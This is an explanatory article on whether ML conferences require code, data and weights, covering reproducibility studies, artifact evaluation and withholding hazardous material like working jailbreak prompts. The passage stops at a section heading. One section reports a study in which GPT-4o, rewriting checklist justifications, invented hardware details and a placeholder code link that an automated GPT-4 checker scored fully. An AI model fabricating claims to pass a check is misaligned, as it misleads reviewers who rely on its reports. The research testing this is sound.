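# Code, data and model release expectations at machine learning conferences, and papers that withhold hazardous details

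## What conferences ask authors to release

Machine learning researchers publish much of their work at large annual conferences rather than in journals. The best known are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Researchers who work on language also have the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). These conferences want results to be reproducible, meaning that someone else who uses the same code and data should get similar results. The text of a paper is rarely enough for that, because results also depend on artifacts, which include the code that ran the experiments, the data, the prompts given to a language model, and the trained models. A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers it has learned,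 and anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it.

NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR all encourage authors to share code, but none of them requires it for an ordinary paper. Some research artifacts could help someone do harm. For instance, a paper on breaking a chatbot's safeguards may rest on a collection of prompts that do break them. Authors sometimes publish the result but withhold the artifact, or cut a passage from the paper. Researchers disagree about whether a conference should then insist on release, accept a stated reason for withholding, or have a few trusted experts inspect the material in confidence.

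### One submission, from upload to publication

Suppose a group trains a model with a new method and submits the paper to the main track of NeurIPS 2026. The steps that follow come from the NeurIPS (2026) handbook for authors, reviewers and chairs.

Authors upload a single PDF to OpenReview, a website that hosts submissions and reviews for all the venues above. Reviewing is double-blind (neither side knows who the other is), so authors remove their names from everything, including code. The PDF contains up to nine pages of main text, then references, appendices and the paper checklist, a form on reproducibility, ethics and social impact that all authors must fill in. Code and data go in a separate, optional ZIP archive of at most 100 MB. NeurIPS encourages authors to include code because it helps reviewers judge the work. The archive should contain the training and evaluation code and a list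 of the other software it needs, and ideally the code should run as is. If it doesn't run on its own, authors have to explain why. The handbook gives two example reasons, special hardware and commercial software.

A hundred megabytes is plenty for code, but it holds only about fifty million model weights at two bytes each, and large language models have billions. In its code and data guidelines as of April 2025, NeurIPS told authors to supply an anonymous link for datasets that do not fit.

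Several reviewers then read the paper. (ICML, which has a similar process, aims for three.) An area chair, a more senior researcher, oversees each paper's reviewers, weighs their reviews and recommends a decision. Senior area chairs supervise the area chairs, and the program chairs run the whole process. Reviewers at NeurIPS give marks from 1 to 4 for quality, clarity, significance and originality, and an overall score from 1 to 6. Reproducibility has no separate mark, but it is part of the definitions of the overall score. A 6 is for papers with "exceptionally strong evaluation, reproducibility, and resources", and a 2 is for papers with faults such as "inadequate reproducibility".

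NeurIPS reviewers may read supplementary material but don't have to. The conference advises anyone who runs submitted code to do so in an isolated environment, since nobody has vetted it. Reviewers may not share the code, give it to an unapproved language model, or use it for anything except the review. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* similarly requires reviewers and chairs to keep everything about a submission confidential. A reviewer who sees an ethical problem can also flag the paper for a separate ethics review.

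Before the authors reply, the area chair writes a first assessment of what would change the outcome. The authors then answer each review in at most 10,000 characters. They cannot revise the paper, upload files or include links, except that they may send the area chair an anonymized link to code if the reviewers asked for it. An author who submitted no code in May may well be asked for it in the summer.

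The authors, reviewers and area chair discuss the paper, and then the reviewers and area chair continue in private. The area chair agrees on a recommendation with the senior area chair, who takes it to the program chairs. The process takes about three months. At ICML 2026, papers were due on January 28 and reviews on March 12, the discussion with authors ran from March 24 to April 7, and authors learned the outcome on April 30.

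After a paper is accepted, its authors prepare a final version, known as the camera-ready, with their names and one extra page of text. NeurIPS makes its firmest request for artifacts at this stage. It "strongly" encourages authors to release code and data "when appropriate", and asks them to replace anonymous links with open ones so that other scientists can reproduce the work. This is still a request, so a paper can appear in the proceedings without code.

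Conferences put little emphasis on releasing model weights. The NeurIPS Code of Ethics, part of the conference handbook, calls for enough information to reproduce the results, which authors can provide through code, a description of the code, data, weights or a description of the computing resources. Authors can therefore comply without releasing weights. ICML's author instructions cover code and data but not trained models.

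### How the expectation arose

Until 2019, NeurIPS allowed authors to include source code in up to 100 MB of supplementary material but did not require it. Fewer than half of the 2018 papers had code by the final version. In 2019 the organizers began a reproducibility program with three parts: a code submission policy, a checklist, and a public challenge to reproduce accepted papers. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020) explain in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* that the organizers acted because unavailable training data, incomplete descriptions of methods, missing or faulty code, or misused statistics too often made results impossible to check.

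The NeurIPS code policy was to "expect (but not require)" code with accepted papers that presented experiments with a new algorithm, and only by the deadline for the final version. Code accompanied 40 percent of papers at submission and 74.4 percent of final versions. In the same year, ICML "highly" encouraged code and told authors that its availability would count in decisions. The share of ICML papers with code rose from 36 percent at submission to 67 percent in the final versions.

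It is hard to tell how much of this the policy caused. ICML reached two thirds with a differently worded appeal, which suggests that habits were changing across the field anyway, and there was no comparison group of papers outside the policy. The 40 and 74.4 percent figures also cover different sets of papers, since only accepted papers have a final version. The lower figure is self-reported, and reviewers confirmed the presence of code for 71.5 percent of the submissions whose authors reported it. Pineau and colleagues drew the modest conclusion that a voluntary policy was sufficient for the time being, and the numbers support it. They were not aiming at full compliance. Some code, such as a script that processes confidential data, may be better left unreleased.

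The organizers also asked reviewers what they had done with the code, and were pleasantly surprised. Reviewers reported code in 5,298 cases. They looked at it in 2,255 of these, or 43 percent, and found it useful for the review in 1,315. In 3,881 cases where there was no code, the reviewer wished there had been. (Whether code also improves a paper's scores is a separate question with its own evidence.)

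Pineau and colleagues list the objections to the policy that they heard most often. Some authors worked with medical or financial data that they could not release. Others, mostly in industry, had built on proprietary software. Some said their experiments needed so much computing power that nobody could rerun them, even with the code. Others argued that shared code spreads its own mistakes, and that writing a method afresh from the paper is the better test. None of the listed objections was that the code itself could be dangerous. The policy was a compromise with privacy, property and limits on computing power, and as far as the record shows, misuse was not among the main concerns its drafters had to address.

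The industry objection mostly did not hold in practice. Authors from companies tended to leave code out of the first submission but supply it by the camera-ready deadline, so missing code at submission is often a poor predictor of whether an author will eventually release it. Papers from companies also had a higher acceptance rate than those from academics.

The reproducibility challenge had started a year earlier, at ICLR 2018. Volunteers, many of them students on graduate courses, picked a paper and tried to reproduce its results. For NeurIPS 2019 they claimed 173 papers, and 84 of their reports went through review. Most reports were too nuanced to reduce to a reproducibility score. For 2026, NeurIPS has made the challenge a conference track for reproducibility papers already accepted by the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, and it strongly recommends that their authors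 share code.

The checklist lasted longest of the three parts. In the 2019 version, authors ticked "yes", "no" or "not applicable" for items such as whether they had described the model clearly, defined their measures, reported error bars and linked to code. They did this once at submission and again with the final version. Authors marked error bars as not applicable to their results in 36 percent of submissions. Thirty-four percent of reviewers found the answers useful for evaluating a paper.

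ICML and EMNLP, one of the main language-processing conferences, adapted the form in 2020. EMNLP's version also drew on a 2019 paper by Jesse Dodge and colleagues about reporting experiments. That version survives in the *Reproducibility Checklist* that NAACL, another language conference, used in 2021. Authors had to report the number of training runs, the average running time, the computing infrastructure, and the range of values they had tried for each hyperparameter (a setting that the researcher fixes before training). The form also included a link to the dataset and a link to downloadable code, which was "recommended for camera ready, though welcome for initial submission". The checklist emphasizes detailed reporting, so that a paper without code would still give a fairly complete account of its experiments.

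In 2021, NeurIPS replaced its reproducibility form and the broader impact statement it had required since 2020 with a single checklist. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) announced the change in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, explaining that authors wanted more guidance and more freedom in how they discussed these topics. Authors now state whether they have included the code, data and instructions needed to reproduce the main experimental results. They may answer "no", and much of the argument about withholding concerns what follows from that answer.

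In 2021 the program chairs also moved the checklist into the paper's template, so that the answers print at the end of the PDF, where reviewers will see them. Authors could still drop the checklist from the final version of an accepted paper that year, but in 2026 NeurIPS requires them to keep it. Any explanation the checklist gives for a missing artifact therefore becomes part of the published paper.

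Most current forms are based on the NeurIPS checklist. ICML based its 2024 paper guidelines on the 2022 version. ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing service of the ACL conferences, based its Responsible NLP Research checklist largely on the 2021 version and added material from the language researchers' earlier form. The checklist counts code, data and models as artifacts, and authors must state whether they cited the creators of artifacts they used, gave the license and documented the contents. Despite its origin in the NeurIPS checklist, it has no question about whether authors release their code.

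### The rules now in force

The table gives the current rules for an ordinary research paper. In ACL Rolling Review, authors submit a paper to one central pool, where reviewers and an area chair assess it. After the reviews are finished, authors can "commit" the paper to a particular conference, whose program chairs decide whether to accept it, or they can revise it and resubmit it to the pool.

| Venue | Is code required? | When it is due | Who sees it |
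|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026, main track | No. Encouraged at submission (optional ZIP, up to 100 MB), strongly encouraged for accepted papers. The checklist is mandatory. | With the submission; on reviewers' request during the response period; with the final version | Reviewers and chairs, in confidence. A link sent on request goes to the area chair. The public gets what authors release with the final version. |
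| ICML 2026 | No. Encouraged, and its availability counts in the decision. | By the paper deadline; authors may add an archival link to the final version | Reviewers and chairs at first. If ICML accepts the paper, everyone. |
| ICLR 2027 | No. Encouraged, along with an optional reproducibility statement. | With the submission, or by a link during the discussion | Everyone, if the code is in the archive or linked in the paper. Reviewers and area chairs only, if the link is in a restricted comment. |
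| ACL Rolling Review, 2026 | Optional. The checklist is mandatory. | With the submission, if at all | Reviewers and area chair, through anonymized files or links |

These rules apply to main-track papers. NeurIPS has a separate track for datasets and evaluations with its own rules, and some conferences in neighboring fields have a committee that inspects or runs the artifacts of accepted papers.

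ICML has the strongest wording on the consequences of not sharing. Since 2019 it has promised in its instructions, in nearly the same words, to take the availability of code into account. Its call for papers also requires every claim to rest on reproducible experiments or sound theory. But neither document tells reviewers how much a missing archive should count against a paper, and reviewers may ignore supplementary material altogether. NeurIPS has, if anything, relaxed its language. In 2019 it "expected" code with certain accepted papers, and in 2026 it "strongly encourages" code where appropriate.

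ICML keeps supplementary material confidential until it decides whether to accept the paper. From 2026, it publishes the original submission of every accepted paper, including its supplementary material. If a researcher uploads a working attack so that reviewers can check it, and the paper is accepted, ICML will publish the attack online even if the researcher removes it from the final version.

ICLR gives authors three ways to share code with reviewers. They can upload an anonymized ZIP archive or link to an anonymous repository in the paper, and in both cases the code becomes public along with the paper. To keep the code out of public view, they can wait until the discussion forums open and post a link in a comment that only the paper's reviewers and area chairs can read. According to ICLR's 2027 call for papers, the discussion with authors begins on November 5, 2026, the day the reviews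 come out, so reviewers will probably have written their first reviews without seeing code shared this way.

ICLR's reproducibility statement is a paragraph at the end of the main text that lists where in the paper, appendix or archive readers can find what they need to reproduce the work. ICLR does not want the details themselves in the statement. An author with nothing to release could still write one that points to the sections describing the method.

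Under ACL Rolling Review's rules, authors should not refer readers for further detail to documents that reviewers cannot see. Authors who withhold a hazardous appendix therefore cannot rely on it to support the paper. Authors also face rejection without review if they repeatedly leave out both the section reference and the justification for relevant checklist questions.

### Which reviews become public

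NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers, along with the area chair's assessment and the discussion with the authors, but keeps the names of reviewers and chairs secret. If a paper is rejected, its authors have two weeks after the decision to choose publication. If they do, the paper appears on OpenReview under their names, marked as rejected. Otherwise it stays private. In 2026, ICML also publishes the reviews and discussion of accepted papers and lets authors opt in for rejected ones.

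ICLR conducts nearly all of its review process in public. Reviews are public from the day they are released, and anyone with an account can join the discussion, though people without an official role in it must post under their own names. After the decisions, ICLR reveals who wrote every paper, accepted or not, and keeps the papers and reviews online permanently. A paper withdrawn after the submission deadline also stays on the site and loses its anonymity immediately. Authors can post a revised version during the discussion, but the site keeps links to the versions they submitted. Under these rules, an author who realizes in November that the September manuscript revealed too much cannot take it back.

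The ACL conferences, by contrast, keep reviews in ACL Rolling Review closed. The organizers do publish the checklists of accepted papers, a practice they said they would resume with ACL 2025. Researchers can also get some of the reviews from the *ARR Data Collection Initiative 2026* (2026), a dataset of reviews, discussions and drafts that includes only cases where both authors and reviewers licensed the material for publication. Its first version covers accepted papers from EACL 2026, the ACL's European conference.

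This affects what outsiders can learn about how withheld material is treated. If an ICLR reviewer complains that the code is missing, anyone can read the complaint, whether or not the paper is accepted. At NeurIPS and ICML, the complaint becomes public only if the paper is accepted or if its authors choose to publish the reviews after a rejection. Anyone who counts such complaints at those two conferences will therefore tend to miss papers that were rejected because of them.

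## The case for requiring code, data and weights

NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR encourage authors to share code but generally don't require it. The USENIX Security Symposium, a leading computer security conference, now requires it unless authors have a good reason not to share, as does one NeurIPS track when a paper's main contribution is software. The argument for extending such rules to every paper begins with readers, who take acceptance as a sign that qualified people have checked the work. Nobody can fully check an experiment that only its authors can run.

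### What reviewers can check

A reviewer who has only the PDF can judge whether an experiment's design makes sense and whether the conclusions follow from the numbers, but not whether the code did what the paper describes. Suppose a paper reports that a new method labels 92 percent of images correctly and an older one 89 percent. The table of results would look just as convincing if some test images had slipped into the training data, or if the older method had been run with poor settings. The text may give no sign of either fault, but someone with the code and data could find it.

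Papers also leave out details that readers need to rebuild the experiment. *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2023) examined 744 papers that used machine learning, published at the four top computer security conferences between 2013 and 2022. Of these, 267 did not describe their hyperparameters at all, and another 165 described only some. The training process was missing from 168 papers.

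Researchers can often rebuild a method from a paper's text. Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, tried to implement 255 papers without using their authors' code, and Olszewski and colleagues give his success rate as 62 percent. Papers without code can therefore still be valuable, but more than a third of these were not reproduced, and a failed attempt is hard to interpret. The result may be false, the paper may leave out a detail, or the person rebuilding the method may have made a mistake. Reviewers don't have time to try, since the NeurIPS review period in 2026 lasted four weeks.

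The main reason to require weights is that retraining a model can take a long time. Some of the models in the 2023 study would have taken months to train, so Olszewski and colleagues stopped training after ten hours and evaluated whatever they had. A second training run may also produce a somewhat different model because training involves chance. Anyone who has the original weights avoids both problems. For one paper on cookie consent notices that came with trained models and thorough instructions, the team reproduced the results with less than ten minutes of work. Only 17 percent of the released artifacts included a trained model.

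### How much a checklist proves

The NeurIPS checklist may not be an adequate substitute for compulsory release, because authors answer it themselves. Even in the 2019 program that Pineau and colleagues described, reviewers could not always find code that authors had reported.

An experiment at NeurIPS 2024 gives better evidence of how reliable the checklist answers are. Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024), in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, built an assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4 and offered it to authors before the submission deadline. Volunteers uploaded a draft with its completed checklist, which had 15 questions and required a written justification for each answer. For each question, the software gave GPT-4 the answer, the justification, the official guidelines and the text of the paper. GPT-4 then commented on any mismatch and gave a score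 of 0, 0.5 or 1. Authors saw green for a 1 and orange, meaning "needs improvement", for anything lower. Reviewers never saw the output.

The assistant reviewed 234 submissions from 184 different papers. Every submission got orange on at least 8 of the 15 questions, and more than half got it on 12 or more. GPT-4 graded too strictly for these ratings to show that NeurIPS checklists are full of errors. Of the 52 survey responses that described problems, 20 were about inaccuracy and 14 were about excessive strictness. Even so, among the 63 authors who answered surveys both before and after using the assistant, 70 percent found it useful and 70 percent planned to change their paper or checklist.

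Authors ran 40 papers through the assistant twice, and for 39 of them they rewrote at least one justification between runs. More than half of the rewritten justifications at least doubled in length. Some authors probably improved their papers as well, but longer justifications alone don't make an experiment easier to reproduce.

Goldberg and colleagues then tested whether an author could cheat. They had a second model, GPT-4o, rewrite the checklist justifications without changing the papers. It made three attempts at each, with the assistant's feedback after every round, and kept its best version. Average scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. The researchers read the new justifications and found that GPT-4o had made up details, which the assistant gave full marks. These included a description of computer hardware that appeared nowhere in the paper and a placeholder web address where the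 code was supposed to be.

The automated checker in this test did not open links. A human reviewer who clicked on the placeholder address would have caught the lie immediately. Goldberg and colleagues do not claim that any real author cheated. The test does show that a persuasive justification takes almost no effort to produce, so someone has to open the artifact to find out whether the justification is true.

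### Errors that stay in the literature

Peer reviewers miss mistakes, so a field also depends on later readers to find them. *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) argues that machine learning is badly set up for this. The big conferences have no editorial board that could remove a flawed paper, and no way for readers or authors to attach a correction. Nobody can compel authors to withdraw a paper after acceptance.

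One of their examples is Doc2Vec, a method for representing documents as lists of numbers. The paper has nearly 14,000 citations, although its second author has said publicly that his co-author's results were not reproducible. In another case, researchers claimed that their new optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training) beat the standard one, but they had tuned the standard one badly. The person who noticed this posted about it only on social media, because he thought the field would not value a publication. In a third example, a 2021 paper on deep reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error, re-examined more than 16 prominent publications, some of them six years old, and concluded that many of the claimed improvements were not improvements.

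Schaeffer and colleagues want NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR to create a track for papers that challenge earlier work. Reviewers would judge whether a critique was rigorous, constructive and about something important, and the criticized paper's authors would have a role in the review. The conference would link an accepted critique to the original paper. The group wrote a sample submission that disputes the central claim of an ICLR 2025 paper, partly through new experiments run with that paper's own code. If that code had not been released, the critics would have had to write their own version first, and the original authors could have blamed any discrepancy on that version.

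These cases only partly support the argument for compulsory release. Some of the errors were in the mathematics. Critics of a prize-winning ICML 2022 paper on privacy, for instance, found that its proof assumed something stronger than what it set out to prove, which readers can see without code. Schaeffer and colleagues also acknowledge that they rely on anecdotes, since there is little peer-reviewed evidence about what happens to critiques after publication. Critics make mistakes too. One group that refuted a defense against manipulated images had to revise its claims after finding errors in its own experiments.

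NeurIPS accepts some work of this kind in 2026. Its new track for the reproducibility challenge should help with visibility, since Schaeffer and colleagues considered the challenge respectable but much less visible than the main conferences. The Evaluations and Datasets track also accepts replication studies and audits of earlier evaluations, including negative results. The proposed track would go further by also taking papers that accept another group's results but dispute the conclusions drawn from them.

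### Released code that does not run

If text and checklists are not enough, conferences could require everyone to post their code, though the 2023 study of security conferences suggests that this would help less than one might expect.

For each of the 744 papers, Olszewski and colleagues looked for code in the paper, on the authors' websites and through search engines. They found it for 298, or 40 percent. They then followed the instructions for each artifact and allowed themselves up to an hour to fix problems. They counted a result as reproduced if they came within 5 percent of the published figure.

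The team got 44 percent of the artifacts to run (they put it at 42 in one passage), and only 28 percent ran without repairs. Twenty percent ran and gave the results in the paper, which is about 60 papers, or 8 percent of the 744. The rest of the working code gave different results or lacked inputs or outputs that the team needed. One paper claimed a gain in performance, but its code printed only "DONE!". The usual causes of failure included software packages that had since changed, missing files and poor instructions.

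The other 92 percent of papers were not necessarily wrong. An hour is not long to get a stranger's research code working, and some of this code was nearly ten years old. Many of the authors could presumably have reproduced their own results at the time. But there were two separate problems. Sixty percent of the papers had no public code, which a strict rule would fix. Most of the public code did not reproduce the results, and fixing that requires someone to run the code, because authors could satisfy a rule that only required a link without improving anything.

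### Artifact evaluation

Many conferences in security have a committee for this purpose. The details vary, but the traditional process goes roughly as follows.

1. The conference accepts a paper through ordinary peer review. Its authors may then submit their artifact to an artifact evaluation committee, which works separately from the paper's reviewers.
2. The authors supply the code and data with instructions, often in a package that contains all the other software it needs. Some conferences also ask for a guide that matches each part of the artifact to a part of the paper.
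3. Committee members follow the instructions and try to run the artifact. At some conferences they report problems to the authors, who can fix them and try again.
4. The committee awards badges, depending on how far it got and on which badges the authors applied for.

The badges generally follow definitions from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that sponsors many computing conferences. In *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences*, Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2025) described three of these badges and tried to run badged artifacts for papers from 2017 to 2023 at two conferences, ACSAC and WiSec. The last column of the table gives the share they could run. An artifact can have more than one badge.

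| Badge | What it certifies | Ran when tested later |
|---|---|---|
| Artifacts Available | The artifact is accessible online. | 20 percent of 20 artifacts |
| Artifacts Functional | The artifact runs with minimal changes. It has documentation, reflects the paper's experiments and covers all of them. | 52 percent of 140 artifacts |
| Results Reproduced | An independent team reproduced the paper's claims. | About two thirds of 22 artifacts |

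Some of the failures were nobody's fault, because the artifact needed hardware or licenses that the team did not have. Others are harder to excuse. One paper with the availability badge linked to an empty repository. Another had all three badges, but its online code produced only supplementary figures. None of the badges certifies that the method is sound, since a committee can reproduce a result that comes from a bug.

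The evidence that the committees make research more reproducible is mixed. A 2023 study by Olszewski and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in code availability before 2020 and from 2020 on (p = 0.068), but the comparison was weak because only one of the four conferences, USENIX Security, had a committee in those years. The 2025 follow-up by Olszewski and colleagues is more informative. It covers 2,009 papers from ACSAC and WiSec, which both set up committees in 2017, and from two similar conferences without committees. At ACSAC, artifacts that went through the committee were somewhere between 7 and 54 percentage points more likely to run than those that did not. At WiSec there was no clear difference.

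WiSec's committee tried the artifact and told the authors the result, while ACSAC's spent a month going back and forth with them. That difference may well explain the gap, but participation was voluntary, and authors with tidy code had more reason to take part. The follow-up also contains a point against making artifacts compulsory. Across the four conferences, the share of papers with artifacts rose from 3 percent in 2013 to 50 percent in 2023, mostly without any requirement.

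Evaluation is also slow. The 2023 study took more than eight person-years, or over a week for each of the 298 artifacts, including the time spent reading the papers. Schaeffer and colleagues count over 27,000 submissions to NeurIPS in 2025. Even if a committee looked only at accepted papers, it would need a very large number of volunteers.

Language models could take over some of this work. In *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs*, Heye, Kindermann and colleagues (2026) gave a model a paper, its code and an isolated computer, and let it install and run software until the code worked or the model stopped. It succeeded with 28 percent of the artifacts that people had been able to run. Better models should raise that share, but for now a human still has to check the output.

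### The strictest rules now in force

NeurIPS comes closest to compulsory release in its Evaluations and Datasets track, which is for papers whose main contribution is a dataset, a benchmark or other evaluation work. Code is part of the submission in this track, while elsewhere at NeurIPS it is supplementary material. NeurIPS (2026) told authors to submit any code and data in final form with the paper by May 6.

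NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers to apply different code requirements to different kinds of paper. Release is mandatory if the main contribution is a reusable program, such as a toolkit for running evaluations, and reviewers must verify that the link works and the code runs. For evaluation tools, the instruction is "No code = reject unless a convincing justification is provided". Analytical or conceptual papers may leave out code, but a separate field on the submission form must explain why. Reviewers then decide whether they can meaningfully assess the claims without it, and if they can't, NeurIPS may reject the paper.

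At NeurIPS, reviewers must be able to access a new dataset without asking its authors personally. Authors can share it through a private link during review, but must make it public by the deadline for the final version, or NeurIPS may remove the paper from the conference and its proceedings. They can withhold a private test set, for example to keep anyone from training a model on the answers, but the public portion must then be the paper's main contribution.

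Each new dataset also needs a Croissant file, a description in a standard format that software can read. *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026) announced that the file must now also cover matters such as the dataset's limitations, likely biases and intended use. NeurIPS checks the files automatically, and this year it rejected submissions without review if they clearly lacked a valid file.

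USENIX Security applies its open science policy to every paper. Its *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2024) introduced the policy for the 2025 symposium and requires authors to make their results publicly available or explain why they can't. Its *Ethics and open science policy* requires them to share artifacts such as datasets, scripts and source code. Papers that don't comply face rejection, even after conditional acceptance.

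For the 2026 USENIX Security Symposium, authors had to give reviewers access to their artifacts during review or explain why not in an open science appendix. After acceptance, the artifact evaluation committee checked that the artifacts were public. According to USENIX Security's *Submission instructions*, a paper that failed this check would lose its acceptance. USENIX (2026) requires the appendix again for the 2027 symposium, and the paper template for CCS 2026, another leading security conference, also includes one.

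The compulsory check at USENIX Security covers only availability. USENIX encourages authors to have the committee test whether the code works and reproduces the results, but does not require it, so the rule does more to prevent missing code than code that doesn't run.

None of these rules addresses weights in much detail. USENIX Security's list of examples does not include trained models, though the word "artifacts" is broad enough to cover them, and the NeurIPS track has detailed requirements only for code and data. The guidelines for the 2024 NeurIPS checklist, which Goldberg and colleagues reprint, allow authors whose contribution is a model to support their results by providing a hosted copy, which others can query without getting the weights.

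### When the artifact is the hazard

The main objection to a strict rule is that it would shut out some of the research that society most needs. If a conference requires the release of prompts that still work against several widely used chatbots, authors must either make those prompts available to anyone who wants to misuse them or go unpublished. If they go unpublished, the people who build defenses may never learn of the problem.

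Both strict venues have anticipated some version of this. In its call for artifacts, USENIX recognizes that authors may be unable to share an artifact because of a license, a confidentiality agreement or "ethical concerns (in some cases, e.g., interview transcripts or zero-day exploits)". A zero-day exploit attacks a software flaw that the maker has not yet had a chance to fix, so the exemption covers dangerous material. USENIX still expects authors to release everything except the part they cannot share, and it rejects papers that withhold artifacts without "a satisfactory reason".

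Authors must submit their justification with the paper for reviewers to judge. Those who are unsure can ask the program chairs and the heads of the artifact committee beforehand. Releasing too much is also risky, because USENIX has reviewers assess the ethics of every submission and may reject a paper on those grounds.

The exemption for data in the NeurIPS track is narrower. Authors can put a dataset behind gated access if this is "necessary for ethical or public-interest reasons", but NeurIPS requires the access procedure to be open to a large section of the public, to work quickly and to last for many years. Gating is "NOT [...] a way to limit access to data for other reasons", and authors who misuse it risk rejection without review. Reviewers check whether the restriction fits the policy and raise any doubts with the area chair. If they are unsure about the ethics, they can ask for an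 ethics review. One of the examples NeurIPS gives is a dataset for testing child-safety safeguards that seems to lack proper gating.

These conditions suit medical records, the example NeurIPS uses, where the danger is careless handling and anyone who completes the training can have access. They don't suit a collection of working attacks that perhaps twenty people should see. An author who withholds code can argue that the justification is convincing, but the track has no similar provision for withholding a whole dataset.

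Defenders of strict rules can reply that the objection applies to a rule without exemptions, which neither venue has. A strict rule mainly stops authors from leaving things out without explanation. In the 2023 study, Olszewski and colleagues found 269 papers whose authors had collected data but not made it accessible. In 243 of them, the authors gave no reason. The others cited sensitive or proprietary data, and the study does not list misuse among the reasons. Some of the authors who gave no reason may have had safety in mind. But if a conference required all of them to explain and granted every request that mentioned danger, it would probably still end up with far more public data.

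A stricter reply is to accept the exclusion of papers that withhold hazardous details, on the grounds that a conference should not endorse a result outsiders cannot check, and that researchers can still warn the affected companies and post their findings elsewhere. This is consistent, but it seems unwise. A false alarm about a dangerous capability can do harm, so hazardous findings need review more than most, and the policy would push them into places with no review. Olszewski and colleagues criticize missing code but accept that there can be legitimate reasons not to publish an artifact. They think the field should decide collectively how to evaluate such papers.

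So the case for a strict rule depends on how well the exemption works, and the exemption is hard to apply if authors withhold the artifact from reviewers too. The reviewers then have to decide from the authors' description whether it is really dangerous, which means relying on self-reports again, the same weakness the checklist had. Artifact committees have occasionally avoided this problem. Of the 21 evaluated papers from USENIX Security 2022 that Olszewski and colleagues looked at, two had user data too sensitive to publish, and their authors showed it only to the committee.

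## The case for accepting a stated reason for withholding

A conference can also let authors decide what to withhold, as long as they state what they withheld and why. The NeurIPS main track works roughly this way, and the rules at ICML and ACL Rolling Review leave room for it. Authors do not have to show anyone the withheld material or prove that it is dangerous. This is less strict than USENIX Security's policy, but there are good arguments for it when the material is hazardous.

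### Why authors may be right to withhold

Suppose researchers discover that one style of prompt gets twelve out of fifteen chatbots to explain how to break into a company's network. Readers will want to know how often the prompts work, which chatbots are vulnerable and how the researchers judged success. The paper can report all of this without including the prompts, which are nearly all a criminal needs. Publishing them would let readers check the success rate, but it would also give criminals a working tool.

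NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) gives the example of machine learning methods for drug discovery that can also be used to design biochemical weapons. Chemists use models that predict toxicity so they can avoid toxic molecules, but someone else can use the same models to search for the most toxic ones. A paper can warn other chemists about this risk in a paragraph. A list of the molecules predicted to be most toxic would teach them little more, but it would be far more useful to a poisoner.

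This argument only works if authors can separate the dangerous detail from what readers need. If a paper's whole contribution is a new attack algorithm, removing the algorithm leaves nothing to review. The detail must also lead fairly directly to the harm. The NeurIPS (2026) paper template makes a similar distinction for discussions of social impact. Authors can reasonably warn that people might use a better generative model to make deepfakes, but they don't need to warn that a general method for training neural networks could speed up the training of deepfake models. That indirect risk would also be a weak reason to withhold the method's code.

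Authors also tend to know more about the hazard than anyone else in the review process. They have worked with the material for months, and they may know which attacks still succeed and whether the affected companies have fixed anything. But they may not know whether an attack would give criminals anything new. Machine learning researchers who write questions about viruses, for example, may not realize which answers are already in textbooks. NeurIPS acknowledged in 2023 that thinking about ethics was still relatively new to many authors. The authors' judgment deserves weight mainly because reviewers have even less information.

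Authors can also release withheld material later, for example once a company has repaired a flaw, but they can't take back what they have already released. So when nobody is sure how dangerous something is, it makes sense to err on the side of withholding it. The main-track rules don't set a date for reconsidering, though, so a temporary restriction can easily become permanent.

If a strict rule pushed hazardous work out of peer review, the work would probably still circulate. NeurIPS lets authors post a paper online before the conference decides on it, and the paper can stay there if it is rejected. The public might well get the same paper without reviewers' corrections or an ethics reviewer's advice on what to release.

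### What the NeurIPS checklist allows

In Question 5 of the NeurIPS checklist, authors state whether their paper provides open access to the data and code, with enough instructions to "faithfully reproduce the main experimental results". They can answer yes, no or not applicable. NeurIPS encourages release but accepts "no", because release may not be possible. Under its guidance, papers "cannot be rejected simply for not including code", unless the code "is central to the contribution (e.g., for a new open-source benchmark)".

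In Question 11, NeurIPS asks whether the paper describes safeguards for the responsible release of data or models with "a high risk for misuse", such as pre-trained language models, image generators and datasets scraped from the internet. Suggested safeguards include usage guidelines, restricted access and safety filters. NeurIPS recognizes that effective safeguards are hard to provide and asks authors to make a good-faith effort.

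In the template, NeurIPS tells authors to justify every answer in one or two sentences. Its separate checklist guidelines describe the justification as optional, but under both versions "no" is acceptable only with a proper justification. The examples given are an experiment that would need too much computing power and a license that the authors could not find, and neither involves danger. The rule that allows authors to withhold hazardous code is therefore a general permission that also covers many other reasons.

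In its 2026 handbook, NeurIPS reminds reviewers that "answering 'no' to some questions is typically not grounds for rejection". A "no" to certain other questions does hurt a paper. NeurIPS also advises reviewers to reward authors, rather than punish them, for being open about limitations and possible negative effects on society.

In Question 4 of its paper checklist, NeurIPS asks whether a paper discloses everything readers need to reproduce the main results, whether or not the code and data are available. It warns that answering "no" "will not be perceived well by the reviewers". Authors may withhold their code for almost any stated reason, but every submission has to offer "some reasonable avenue for reproducibility". For a new language model, that could be a hosted copy or instructions for building a similar dataset. Authors may restrict access, for instance to registered users, as long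 as other researchers have some way to reproduce or verify the results.

The NeurIPS questions do not fully fit hazardous material. In question 5, NeurIPS promises not to reject a paper just for omitting code, but the promise does not mention data. Question 11 covers data and models but not code, so it does not obviously apply to an attack program. It is also written for authors who are releasing something. Authors who release nothing can reasonably call that their safeguard, but NeurIPS does not list it as one.

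NeurIPS requires a paper to stand alone without its appendix, and authors may not move experiments there if the main claims depend on them. If a paper follows this rule, its authors should be able to remove an appendix of working attack prompts without weakening the central argument.

### Clauses that pull apart

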